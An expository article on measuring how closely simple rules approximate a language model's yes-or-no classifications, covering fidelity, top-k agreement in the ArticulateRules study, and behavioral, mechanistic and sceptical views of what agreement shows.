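# Approximating a language model's yes-or-no classifications with simple rules, and what agreement between rule and model shows

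## What it means for a rule to approximate a model's classifications

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, or True or False. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text, and with a suitable prompt or some extra training, it can classify text by predicting a label as the next token. The labels are often correct. But a network with billions of numerical weights contains no readable rule such as "if the text mentions a lizard, answer True", so anyone who wants to know how it classifies texts has to examine the weights or describe its behavior from its inputs and outputs.

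Researchers can easily look for a rule that approximates a model's yes-or-no classifications without examining the model's internals. They write a short, explicit rule, apply both the rule and the model to the same texts, and count how often the two labels match. If the labels match on nearly all of the texts, the rule approximates the model's classifications on those texts. Researchers disagree about what else such a match shows.

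### From language model to yes-or-no classifier

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The prompt lists some labelled inputs and ends with an unlabelled one, and the model's continuation supplies the missing label. This is called in-context learning, or few-shot classification. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) used a typical layout. Each prompt began with a short instruction that inputs matching a pattern get the label True and the rest get False. Then came 32 or 64 labelled inputs, most of them five words long, followed by the input to classify. The model ran at temperature 0, which means it always output its most probable token, and a program checked its answer.

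The classifier that a rule approximates includes the labelled examples in the prompt as well as the model's weights. In the preprint *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) writes the classifier as f(x; S), where x is the input and S is the set of labelled examples. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 92.5% of the time after eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% of the time, with the same weights, after eight examples with the labels swapped. Krishna Kumar also discarded every output that matched no label. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, this removed 12.2% of outputs when the prompt held no examples. A percentage computed after discarding these outputs covers only the inputs that got a readable label.

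In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, also a preprint, Gao (2026) traced the process inside three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The network stores the class of each example in the prompt at the position of the label that follows it. For a new input, other parts of the network retrieve the label whose stored class fits. This kind of look-up can give the same labels as a short rule even if no part of the network represents the rule explicitly.

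Finetuning trains a model further on labelled texts, which changes its weights or adds a few new ones. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025), a preprint on classifying patents, compares two versions. In one, a small extra layer turns the vector the model computes at the text's last token into a score for each class. In the other, the model is trained to write the label in reply to a prompt, and the software accepts only strings from the list of labels. Neither version did significantly better in the main comparisons. Prompting and finetuning can also be combined. Sherburn and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on prompts that each contained 32 labelled examples.

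For a yes-or-no task, each of these set-ups gives a function f that takes a text and returns True or False. This function consists of the model's weights, the prompt, and the step that reads off the label.

### Rules, distributions and agreement

A rule, written r, is an explicit test that labels every input True or False. So "contains the word 'dog'" isn't a rule until it specifies whether "DOG" counts, as Sherburn and colleagues point out. A rule function is a template that becomes a rule once its blanks are filled. For example, "contains the word W" becomes "contains the word 'lizard'" when W is "lizard". Some templates have two blanks, and some, such as "contains a digit", have none. Sherburn and colleagues generated their dataset, ArticulateRules, from templates like these.

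Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, that is, a way of drawing texts. The agreement between f and r on D is

A(f, r; D) = P( f(x) = r(x) ), with x drawn from D.

In practice, researchers draw a sample of inputs and report the share on which the rule's label matches the model's. Many papers call this fidelity. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) defines both this share and the probability that the two labels match on a randomly drawn input, also expressed as one minus the probability that they differ.

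The second form shows that agreement depends on the rule r and the distribution D as well as on the model f. Once f and r are fixed, so is the set of inputs on which they differ, and D determines how often a draw lands in that set. If f and r match on at least one input and differ on at least one other, some choice of D produces any given agreement between 0 and 100%. The claim "A simple rule captures 95% of this model's behaviour" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rule and how the inputs are drawn.

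The experiments by Ozaki and colleagues show how narrow D can be. They studied four BERT-type models, an older kind of language model that fills in a blank in a sentence. Every test sentence had a blank for the pronoun, followed by a period of birth, a place and an occupation. With 5 periods, 9 places and 8 occupations, there were 360 such sentences. The models nearly always filled the blank with "she" or "he", so they can be treated as yes-or-no classifiers. The most frequent rule in the approximations was that "nurse" goes with "she". Any agreement figure from these experiments applies only to those 360 sentences and doesn't show which pronoun the same models would choose in a news report.

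For a prompted or finetuned model, an input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the examples in the prompt or training set, and out-of-distribution if it comes from elsewhere or has been altered in a way those examples were not. Sherburn and colleagues made out-of-distribution inputs by changing a word's case, replacing it with a synonym, or putting a space inside it. The rule is applied again to the altered text, so "Contains the word 'scripts'" gives False for an input in which the word has become "scr ipts".

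A person can write the rule in advance, but more often an algorithm searches for a rule or simpler model that fits the model's outputs. The result is called a surrogate. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) distinguish global surrogates, which approximate the whole model, from local ones, which approximate it only near one input. In both cases they treat conclusions about the model as conditional on high fidelity.

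The practice is older than language models. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a label. TREPAN submits inputs to the network, including made-up ones, records the labels it returns, and grows a tree to reproduce them, all without examining the network's internals. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions and measured its accuracy and its fidelity to the network on held-out data.

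### Eight inputs and two rules

Here is the calculation on a set small enough to check by eye. The inputs and the model's labels are invented.

| No. | Input | Model | Contains "lizard" | Starts with "lizard" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | lizard stone river paper green | True | True | True |
| 2 | lizard cloud table seven bread | True | True | True |
| 3 | window lizard horse music salt | True | True | False |
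| 4 | garden plane lizard voice coat | True | True | False |
| 5 | silver motor apple field lizard | False | True | False |
| 6 | winter glass doctor lemon street | False | False | False |
| 7 | market pencil ocean paint chair | False | False | False |
| 8 | candle bridge gecko mouse north | True | False | False |

The rule "contains 'lizard'" matches the model on inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, so its agreement is 6/8, or 75%. The rule "starts with 'lizard'" matches the model on inputs 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, so its agreement is 5/8, or 62.5%.

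The two rules give different labels only on inputs 3, 4 and 5. On the other five, either both rules match the model or both miss. Both miss on input 8, which lowers their agreement figures equally. The 12.5-point gap therefore comes entirely from inputs 3, 4 and 5, where the model's label matches "contains" twice and "starts with" once.

Agreement can change with the input distribution even when the model stays the same. If "lizard" appears only as the first word, inputs 3, 4 and 5 never occur. On the remaining five, both rules score 4/5, or 80%. Both scores are higher than before, and agreement no longer distinguishes the rules. More generally, if inputs 3 to 5 have a total probability of w, split evenly, and the other five evenly split the rest, the agreement of "contains" is 0.8(1 − w) + (2/3)w and that of "starts with" is 0.8(1 − w) + (1/3)w, so the gap is w/3. When w = 3/8, these formulas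 give the original 75% and 62.5%. A distribution that puts most of its weight on input 5, where "lizard" comes last, would reverse the ranking.

### Model, rule and correct label

Most datasets also include a correct label for each input. Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model matches the correct label, and the rule's accuracy is the share on which the rule does. Both are percentages over the same inputs as the agreement figure, so the three figures are easy to confuse.

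In a synthetic task, a model's agreement with a rule can be the same as its accuracy. If the correct labels in the table come from the rule "contains 'lizard'", then matching the rule means matching the correct label, and the model's accuracy is also 75%. A known rule generates the labels for each task in ArticulateRules, so Sherburn and colleagues can use a model's accuracy to measure how closely that rule approximates the model. Accuracy measures agreement only with the rule that generated the labels, so agreement with any other rule must be counted separately.

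People usually assign the labels for real text, and there may be no short rule that reproduces them. Suppose an annotator marks an input True if it names a reptile. Input 8 mentions a gecko, so its correct label is now True, while the other inputs keep the labels that "contains 'lizard'" gave them. The model misclassifies only input 5 and the rule misclassifies only input 8, so both are 87.5% accurate, but they agree on only six of the eight inputs.

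This is why comparing two accuracy scores cannot replace comparing labels one input at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for rules that describe models of tabular data, for this reason requires rule and model to match on individual inputs as well as be about equally accurate. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) also reports both performance and agreement when it compares language models with two simple text classifiers, nearest neighbours and logistic regression, given the same labelled examples.

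The model's accuracy, the rule's accuracy and the agreement between them constrain one another. Because there are only two labels, the model and the rule agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If the model is right on a share p of inputs and the rule on a share q, their agreement A is at least p + q − 1 and at most 1 − |p − q|. For example, if each is right on 90% of inputs, they may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of inputs. The share of inputs on which both are right is (A + p + q − 1)/2.

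Craven and Shavlik published all three for each of their four datasets:

| Data | Network correct | Tree correct | Tree matches network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In each of the first two rows, the tree is about three points less accurate than the network, but it repeats a much larger share of the network's mistakes on the heart data than on the promoter data. The accuracies alone don't show this difference. If both are treated as two-class tasks, the formula implies that network and tree are both wrong on about 13.9% of the heart cases. The network is wrong on 15.5%, so the tree repeats roughly nine in ten of its mistakes. On the promoter data, both are wrong on about 3.8% of cases and the network is wrong on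 9.4%, so the tree repeats about four in ten. The promoter tree gives the correct answer more often than it gives the network's answer.

The tree gives the right label in some cases where the network does not. That is a defect in a description of the network, though it may be welcome to someone who wants a good classifier. Ozaki and colleagues therefore hold that fidelity matters more than accuracy when the aim is to approximate a model. *NN2Rules* (2022), a later method that extracts lists of rules from neural networks, reports fidelity separately for test cases the network gets wrong, since people often consult explanations to understand a model's errors.

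A rule that closely matches a model may also be a poor predictor of the real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers rather than classes, and so measured fidelity by goodness of fit instead of label agreement. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. Work on real text now tends to report fidelity and predictive performance separately. For example, *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from models that flag harmful text and lists fidelity and loss of performance in separate columns.

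## How top-k agreement is measured

Nobody can list every rule that a language model might be following, so Sherburn and colleagues wrote 29 rule functions and generated classification problems from each one. A model's top-k agreement is its average agreement with the k functions whose labels it reproduced best. They reported it for k = 3, separately for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

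They used these figures to select the rule functions that fitted each model. They wanted to know whether a model can state the rule behind its own labels, and they could grade such a statement only if they already had a rule that closely fitted the model's behavior.

### Rule functions and inputs

The simplest rule functions in ArticulateRules check for one thing, such as "contains the word W", "ends with the word W" or "contains a digit". Others join such tests with "and", "or" and "not", for example "contains the words W or W' but not both". The rest depend on counting or order, such as "contains the word W at least k times" or "words are in alphabetical order". A short program can check all of them. None needs a person to judge the label, as "is this film review favorable?" would.

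An unaltered input is a list of five lower-case words or digits, such as "gun surprise 4 valley floor". The English words come from the 1,000 most common, excluding function words such as "the" and "of", and the French words come from a list of 100 common ones.

### The prompt

The in-context test uses the longer version of the prompt, with 64 labelled examples. Its instruction describes the pattern as "very simple and explainable in plain English", which is a substantial hint, since it tells the model to look for a short rule. Here is a shortened version of a prompt that Sherburn and colleagues published, with the instruction paraphrased and the examples reordered:

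```
[Instruction: the label is True for inputs that fit a simple pattern,
False for the rest. Label the last input.]

Input: stick iron card differ foot
Label: True

Input: simple famous carte run truck
Label: False

Input: cardinal unit many allow stand
Label: False

Input: The input contains the word "card".
Label: False

[60 more labelled examples]

Input: felt card continent
Label:
```

The rule is "contains the word 'card'", so the right answer is True. Three of the four examples shown are near misses. "Carte" is a French word for card, and "cardinal" begins with the same letters. The fourth example reads like a hint but is labelled False, presumably because the quotation marks and full stop attached to the word prevent an exact match.

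Half of the 64 examples are altered inputs like these. Without them, the prompt would give no clue as to whether "CARD" counts.

The authors chose the other numbers in the design based on trial runs and a budget. They solved problems by hand and found that a person needs at least 16 unaltered examples, eight True and eight False, to work out every rule. They used 32 problems per rule function because about 20 were enough to reduce the standard error to an acceptable level. They also wanted other laboratories to be able to repeat the whole in-context evaluation for tens or hundreds of dollars.

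### Out-of-distribution inputs

For the out-of-distribution test, the program alters the final input. Here is how five of the alterations would affect the invented input "lamp receive stone paper green" under the rule "contains the word 'receive'":

| Alteration | Altered input |
| --- | --- |
| Changed case | lamp RECEIVE stone paper green |
| Inserted space | lamp rec eive stone paper green |
| Synonym | lamp obtain stone paper green |
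| Misspelling | lamp recieve stone paper green |
| Markdown styling | lamp \*receive\* stone paper green |

If only exact matches count, all five changes turn the rule's label from True to False. Other changes may not affect the label. The final input in the prompt above is missing two of its five original words, but the rule still labels it True because "card" remains. Moving a word can change the label under "starts with the word W" but not under "contains the word W".

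The paper's main text and its table of results for each alteration both give 15 alterations, but an appendix lists 17. Homophones ("wait" becomes "weight") and added punctuation appear only in the appendix. These two account for the difference if "adversarial input using GPT-3" in the appendix is the same alteration as "infill trick" in the results table, which seems likely.

The prompt's examples never include the alteration under test. If the final input has a word in changed case, the 64 examples may contain misspellings and inserted spaces but no changed case. The model has to infer by analogy that "RECEIVE" probably doesn't count, since "recieve" and "rec eive" didn't. This makes the test demanding. It is also slightly odd, because without direct evidence on whether case matters, a case-sensitive rule and a case-insensitive one can both fit everything in the prompt, yet only the case-sensitive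 rule is scored as correct.

Half of the prompt's examples are altered, so some in-distribution inputs are altered too, with kinds of alteration that already appear in the prompt. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects the effect of unfamiliar alterations more than the effect of alteration in general.

### The procedure

For each model, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Give the model the 32 in-distribution problems for each of the 29 rule functions, and record the share of its labels that match the rule.
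2. Rank the rule functions by this share and keep the k highest.
3. Average the k shares. This is the in-distribution top-k agreement.
4. Give the model the out-of-distribution problems for the same k rule functions, and record the share of matching labels for each function.
5. Average these k shares. This is the out-of-distribution top-k agreement.

In symbols, write a_in(F) and a_out(F) for the model's agreement with rule function F on the two kinds of input, and T for the set of k functions with the highest a_in. The two figures are

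top-k in-distribution = (1/k) Σ a_in(F), summed over F in T

top-k out-of-distribution = (1/k) Σ a_out(F), summed over the same T.

The set T depends only on the in-distribution scores. Here are invented scores, in percent, for two models and six rule functions:

| Rule function | Model A, in | Model A, out | Model B, in | Model B, out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains W | 100 | 96 | 88 | 84 |
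| Contains a digit | 97 | 90 | 97 | 70 |
| Starts with W | 94 | 84 | 84 | 80 |
| Ends with W | 75 | 62 | 81 | 77 |
| Repeats W | 72 | 60 | 94 | 85 |
| Alphabetical order | 50 | 52 | 91 | 79 |

With k = 3, the functions used for model A are "contains W", "contains a digit" and "starts with W". Its in-distribution average is (100 + 97 + 94)/3 = 97, and its out-of-distribution average is (96 + 90 + 84)/3 = 90. The functions used for model B are "contains a digit", "repeats W" and "alphabetical order". Its averages are (97 + 94 + 91)/3 = 94 in-distribution and (70 + 85 + 79)/3 = 78 out-of-distribution. B's out-of-distribution score of 84 on "contains W" is higher than two of the three scores in its average, but it doesn't count because B's in-distribution score on that function was too low to make the top three.

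If more than k functions tie for the highest score, accuracy alone can't determine which k to select. This can easily happen with a strong model and only 32 problems per function.

These shares differ a little from agreement as defined earlier, which compares one classifier with one rule on many inputs. Here both the rule and the classifier change whenever the prompt has a new word in the blank and new labelled examples, and each pair gets very few test inputs. A share of 31/32 means that, across different prompts with examples of this type of rule, the model nearly always labelled the next input as the rule would.

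### Results for five models

Sherburn and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4 and on four models of the GPT-3 family. From smallest to largest, these four are Ada, Babbage, Curie and davinci. Davinci has 175 billion parameters and is the model they call GPT-3. The top-3 figures, in percent, are:

| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.12 | 6.88 |
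| GPT-3 (davinci) | 98.96 | 89.79 | 9.17 |
| Curie | 93.75 | 76.11 | 17.64 |
| Babbage | 91.67 | 72.64 | 19.03 |
| Ada | 95.83 | 82.15 | 13.68 |

All five models score above 90% in-distribution, so those scores hardly separate them. Each model gives 96 answers, 32 for each of three functions, and the averages correspond to no mismatches for GPT-4, one for GPT-3, four for Ada, six for Curie and eight for Babbage. The out-of-distribution scores are spread over 20 points but don't follow model size, since Ada, the smallest, scores higher than both Babbage and Curie.

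The paper concludes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 are the only models whose classifications are closely approximated by their top three rule functions on both kinds of input. It gives 90% agreement on unseen alterations as an example of a suitable standard, and GPT-3 falls just under it. Each of the five out-of-distribution averages matches, after rounding, a whole number of answers out of 1,440, which is the total that 32 problems for each of 15 alterations and three functions would give. If that is the total, GPT-3 gave 1,293 matching labels, three short of 90%. That gap is well within sampling error, so it's reasonable to group GPT-3 with GPT-4, although only GPT-4 would meet a strict 90% standard.

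These models are old, since the authors finished most of the work by June 2023. No run of the test on a newer model appears to have been published as of October 2026. Running one wouldn't be hard, because the authors released their code in March 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *articulate-rules*, a catalog page for that code, reproduces the commands for testing a model on a chosen rule and alteration with OpenAI's evaluation software. Newer work on related questions uses other tasks. For example, in the preprint *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), models have to infer a labelling rule from sets of objects that differ in color, size and shape, so its scores can't be added to the table above.

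A run on current models might also need a different k or harder rules. GPT-4 already matched its top three functions on every in-distribution problem, and a stronger model would probably tie at 100% on many more of the 29, leaving little basis for selecting the top k.

### Limits of a top-3 figure

Each model's average covers only its own best rule functions, so the models in the table may have been scored on different functions. Ada's lead over Curie could mean that Ada follows simple rules more closely, or just that agreement with its three functions drops less when the inputs change. In the invented scores above, model A beats model B by 90 to 78 on out-of-distribution top-3 agreement, but B has the higher out-of-distribution average over all six functions, 79.2 against 74. A proper comparison would have to score the models on the same rule functions.

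The top-three average also leaves out the other 26 functions. Sherburn and colleagues published GPT-3's scores on all 29 from a separate in-distribution test, which used 32 unaltered examples per prompt and no finetuning. The scores ranged from 96.7% for "contains the word W" and "contains a digit" to 40% for "words are in alphabetical order". The best three average 95.6%, the best ten 91.7%, and all 29 only 74.3%. An in-distribution top-k figure cannot rise as k grows, because each added function scores no higher than those already in the average. A small k can therefore make agreement look higher than it is across the full set, so readers need to know k to interpret the figure.

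This matters much more to someone who takes 93% as a description of how GPT-4 classifies text in general than it does for the paper's own purpose. The paper needed only some rules that fitted each model, and three were enough to start asking the model about them. Choosing the best three after looking at all 29 scores also raises the in-distribution average, because it favours rules that scored well by luck. This selection effect needs separate treatment.

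### Agreement on the next token

Other papers use "top-k" for measures that count something else. One of them, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), also compares a language model with simple rules, but for predicting the next token of ordinary text. Its rules are based on n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. The most basic rule looks up the last few tokens of a text in the training data and counts which tokens came next.

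Nguyen widened the family by letting a rule keep each recent token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that any token fits. Take a text that ends in "the tired dog". One rule counts what followed "the tired dog" in the training data. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". With a wildcard, a third counts what followed "the", any one token, and "dog". Each rule gives a possible next token t the probability

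R(t) = (times t follows the pattern) / (times any token follows the pattern).

There are 378 distinct rules of this kind that use up to seven tokens of context. For each context, Nguyen compared the model's probabilities p with a rule's probabilities q by the distance ½ Σ |p − q|, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they share no possible token. The rule with the smallest distance is the best rule for that context. Top-1 accuracy measures how often the model and the best rule have the same most likely next token. The highest accuracy was 79% on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, and 68% on Wikipedia.

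The "1" in this measure refers to the single most likely token, whereas the k in top-k agreement is the number of rule functions. More importantly, Nguyen picks the best rule for each context after seeing the model's prediction, while top-k agreement keeps a rule function fixed across all its problems. With yes-or-no labels, choosing the rule separately for each input would make the measure worthless, because switching between "contains 'lizard'" and "does not contain 'lizard'" after seeing each label would give 100% agreement with any model. Nguyen's 79% is still informative because a next-token prediction has thousands of possible answers and the rules must draw theirs from the training data. But Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because it gives no way to predict which rule will fit the next context.

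He trained five models on the same stories in different orders and compared their predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts. Where the models nearly agreed with one another, one of the n-gram rules usually came close to their predictions, even if the context was rare in the training data. The best-fitting rules were simple early in training and used more of the context later.

### Overlap between lists of features

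In research on explaining individual classifications, k is usually the number of top-ranked features compared, such as the words that most influenced a label. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines feature agreement as the fraction of features that two explanations share among their top k. If one method lists "refund", "angry" and "late" for a complaint, and another lists "refund", "late" and "order", their top-3 feature agreement is 2/3. Explanations that share a word can still differ on whether it counts for or against the label, so the paper also defines a stricter measure that counts a shared feature only if both explanations give it the same sign.

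Top-k agreement can fall quickly as k grows. *PLEX* (2025) presents a method for finding the words that influence a language model's classifications, and compares its word lists with those from LIME, an older method for the same purpose. When the task was detecting emotions in sentences, the two methods picked the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their overlap was 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three.

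The lists can also come from the models themselves. The preprint *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compares the three features that different models cite as most important to their decisions. The average overlap between two models' lists was 0.729 when the task was monitoring prompts and 0.676 when it was recommending advisors. The preprint separately measures whether the cited features match the decisions the models actually made.

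## Three views of what high agreement shows

On unfamiliar kinds of input, GPT-4 gave the same label as its three best rule functions 93% of the time. Someone with a behavioral view may conclude that these rules explain the model's classifications. Someone with a mechanistic view may say that the rules describe its outputs but leave its workings unknown. A sceptic may worry about the 7% of cases where the model and the rules disagreed.

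Much of the dispute is over what "faithful" means. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. This definition of faithfulness doesn't specify what counts as a reasoning process or how to compare a network's process with a rule.

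### The behavioral view

Sherburn and colleagues write that evidence about how a model solves a task can come from its weights and internal activity or from its outputs across many variations of the task. They use the outputs. They define an explanation as faithful if it correctly describes how the model labels a "sufficiently wide range" of inputs that were not among its examples, including both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. If a model's stated rule differs from the one that generated the labels, they still count the stated rule as correct if it describes the model's outputs on a wide range of inputs.

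The case for this definition runs roughly as follows.

1. Users of a classifier encounter its outputs. A spam filter's label decides whether a message arrives, whatever happened inside the network.
2. Anyone who can submit inputs can compare a rule with the outputs, even if a company keeps the weights private. Examining the internals means finding the parts responsible for a behavior and interpreting each one, which takes a lot of time.
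3. A rule that matches the model on varied inputs lets people predict its labels without running it.
4. So a rule that matches widely enough does the job of an explanation.

Work on explanations in ordinary language gives the third step some experimental support. In the preprint *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question, a model's answer and a changed version of the question. The participants guessed how the model would answer the changed version, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations made their guesses more accurate. When language models did the guessing, the explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Hong and Roth began by doubting that such explanations reflect the model's real decision process,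 so their result suggests that an explanation can help with prediction even if it isn't strictly faithful. However, their explanations were free text, and a short rule might be more or less helpful.

Inferring matching reasoning from matching outputs requires a further premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They find this assumption behind the common practice of using fidelity to measure faithfulness. If a rule and a model give different labels to some input, the model isn't computing that rule. But the assumption is false in general, because two programs can give the same label to every possible text by different steps. For example, one program can return True as soon as it finds "lizard", while another counts every "lizard" and returns True if the count is above zero.

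A defender of the behavioral view can drop its false half and say that differences with no effect on outputs don't matter. The defender is then consistent, but can no longer claim anything about the model's internal process, which is what Sherburn and colleagues set out to learn about.

They acknowledge that a model could match "contains the word 'lizard'" on 100% of altered inputs and still be using "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. They think this is unlikely, given what models learn in training, but logically possible. They therefore aim only to check that the model is as close as feasible to using the known rule.

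Testing a text that contains "zyrpluk" but not "lizard" would reveal the odd rule, whereas the two lizard programs give the same output on every text. Someone who cares only about outputs can ignore the difference between the programs but has to worry about "zyrpluk", because users might submit the input that nobody tested. More varied tests reduce this risk without removing it. A list of 1,000 words, about the size of the English list in ArticulateRules, yields 10^15 five-word inputs before any alterations, and the definition doesn't specify how many of them, or which kinds, make a range "sufficiently wide".

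### The mechanistic view

On the mechanistic view, a rule explains a model only if the model's internal states play the roles that the rule assigns to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's preprint *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioral faithfulness, where explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal mechanisms. An explanation that produces the same outputs by a different algorithm has only behavioral faithfulness. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that methods fitted from outside to a finished model typically aim only for behavioral faithfulness.

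But this standard needs a definition of what it means for an internal state to play a role, because no part of a network is labeled "lizard detector". The most developed definition comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this theory to distinguish a simple algorithm that is a faithful interpretation of a network from one that is a "just-so" story unconnected to the network's workings.

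The theory treats both the network and the rule as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, plus a function for each variable that computes its value from others. An intervention overrides one of these functions, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The rule is an abstraction of the network if there is a translation between the two under which interventions have matching effects:

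τ( Run(L, i) ) = Run( H, ω(i) ), for every permitted intervention i.

Here L is the low-level network and H is the high-level rule, written out as a series of steps. Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished. The map τ translates the network's values into the rule's, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the rule. The result must be the same whether a researcher changes the network and then translates the resulting values, or translates the change first and applies it to the rule.

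*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example of what this adds to agreement. The input is four digits, each 0 or 1. The rule checks whether the first two digits match, then whether the last two match, and returns True if the two checks give the same result. So 1100 gets True because both pairs match, 1001 gets True because neither does, and 1101 gets False because only the first pair matches.

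Two systems give the rule's label on all 16 inputs. System A is a small neural network in which one pair of units shows whether the first two digits match and another pair does the same for the last two. The output depends on both pairs. In system B, one part records whether the first two digits match, but nothing else depends on it. A separate part computes the answer from all four digits at once, and the system outputs that answer.

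Agreement is 100% for both systems. To tell them apart, take the input 1101 and force the state for "the first two digits match" from yes to no:

| | Rule | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary run on 1101 | False | False | False |
| Same input, state forced to "no match" | True | True | False |

With the state forced, neither pair counts as matching, so the rule's answer becomes True. System A's answer changes too, but System B's stays the same because the altered state doesn't affect its output.

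If the only interventions allowed are choices of input, and only outputs are compared, the requirement reduces to ordinary agreement. Geiger and colleagues make this point about LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one's outputs near a single input. LIME's measure of fidelity treats each model as just an input and an output, so it gives no information about the steps in between.

A rule as short as "contains the word 'lizard'" has few steps between input and label to check. To implement it, the network would need some internal state that tracks whether "lizard" is present and determines the label.

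The argument for giving this extra evidence to people who care about outputs is that it can help predict them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in another preprint, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, that language has too many possible inputs for behavioral tests to cover. They assume that a model that is consistently right must have a systematic solution to the task. If researchers can identify that solution inside the model, they have reason to expect right answers on new inputs as long as the model keeps using it. Huang and colleagues report that signals based on such mechanisms predicted correctness on out-of-distribution inputs better than the alternatives they tried.

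Without evidence of this kind, an agreement figure shows only how often the rule has matched the model in past cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model seen only through its inputs and outputs to an oracle, whose next statement people can believe only for outside reasons, such as its past success.

A rule that has matched a model on many varied inputs will probably match it on more inputs of the same kinds, and we can infer this without examining the network's internals. Some defenders of the mechanistic view therefore go too far when they claim that only a matching mechanism gives any reason to expect agreement on untested inputs. Knowledge of the mechanism helps most with inputs of a new kind, for which past agreement is weak evidence. Even then it doesn't guarantee agreement, since a network may use one mechanism on familiar inputs and another elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define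 explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs, and the method that Huang and colleagues propose checks the mechanism again on each new input.

The translation between network and rule causes a deeper difficulty. In trained networks, a single variable of the rule usually corresponds to a pattern spread over many units, so researchers have to allow some translation before they look for a match, but allowing too much makes the standard meaningless. For example, if a researcher counts the last two digits as "matching" whenever system B's two parts hold the same value, the result is correct on every input. If the researcher may rewrite how the parts compute their values, as well as fix the values, system B passes the test too. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether such a system really implements the rule, and they connect the question to an old worry in philosophy that, under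 loose enough mappings, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They suggest judging translations by what people want from an explanation, especially help with generalization and prediction, and don't offer a fixed list of permitted ones.

Mechanistic tests also rarely give a perfect match in practice. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow degrees of faithfulness, which depend on how the researcher samples interventions and averages the results. So a score for internal match, like an agreement figure, should come with a description of what the researcher sampled and from where.

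### The sceptical view

The best-known criticism of approximating complex models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), she argues against using surrogates to explain a "black box", a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She writes mainly about uses such as parole and medicine, and about finding faults in models.

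She writes that explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. So a simple surrogate for a model that really is complicated must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any particular one, so the explanations give the user no good reason to trust the black box.

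A network with billions of weights can still compute something simple on a particular task, so a surrogate for it need not be wrong. On a synthetic task such as "contains the word 'lizard'", a short rule might match the model exactly. Rudin allows for this case, and says the original model would then be interpretable and people could use the rule instead. Jacovi and Goldberg accept the claim that a surrogate must be wrong, and appeal to the pigeonhole principle. They argue that an approximation discards information, so it will diverge from the model's reasoning on some inputs. With yes-or-no labels, there are more than a billion ways to label 30 inputs True or False, so a list of a million rules must miss nearly all of them. But this doesn't show that a given model's labels are among those missed.

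The claim that users can't tell where the explanation fails also depends on whether they can see the model's label. If they can run both the rule and the model on an input, they can check whether the labels differ. The problem arises when the rule replaces the model, or when someone uses it to predict a case in advance. Even when the mismatch is visible, a person whose case falls in the 10% where rule and model disagree still has no explanation.

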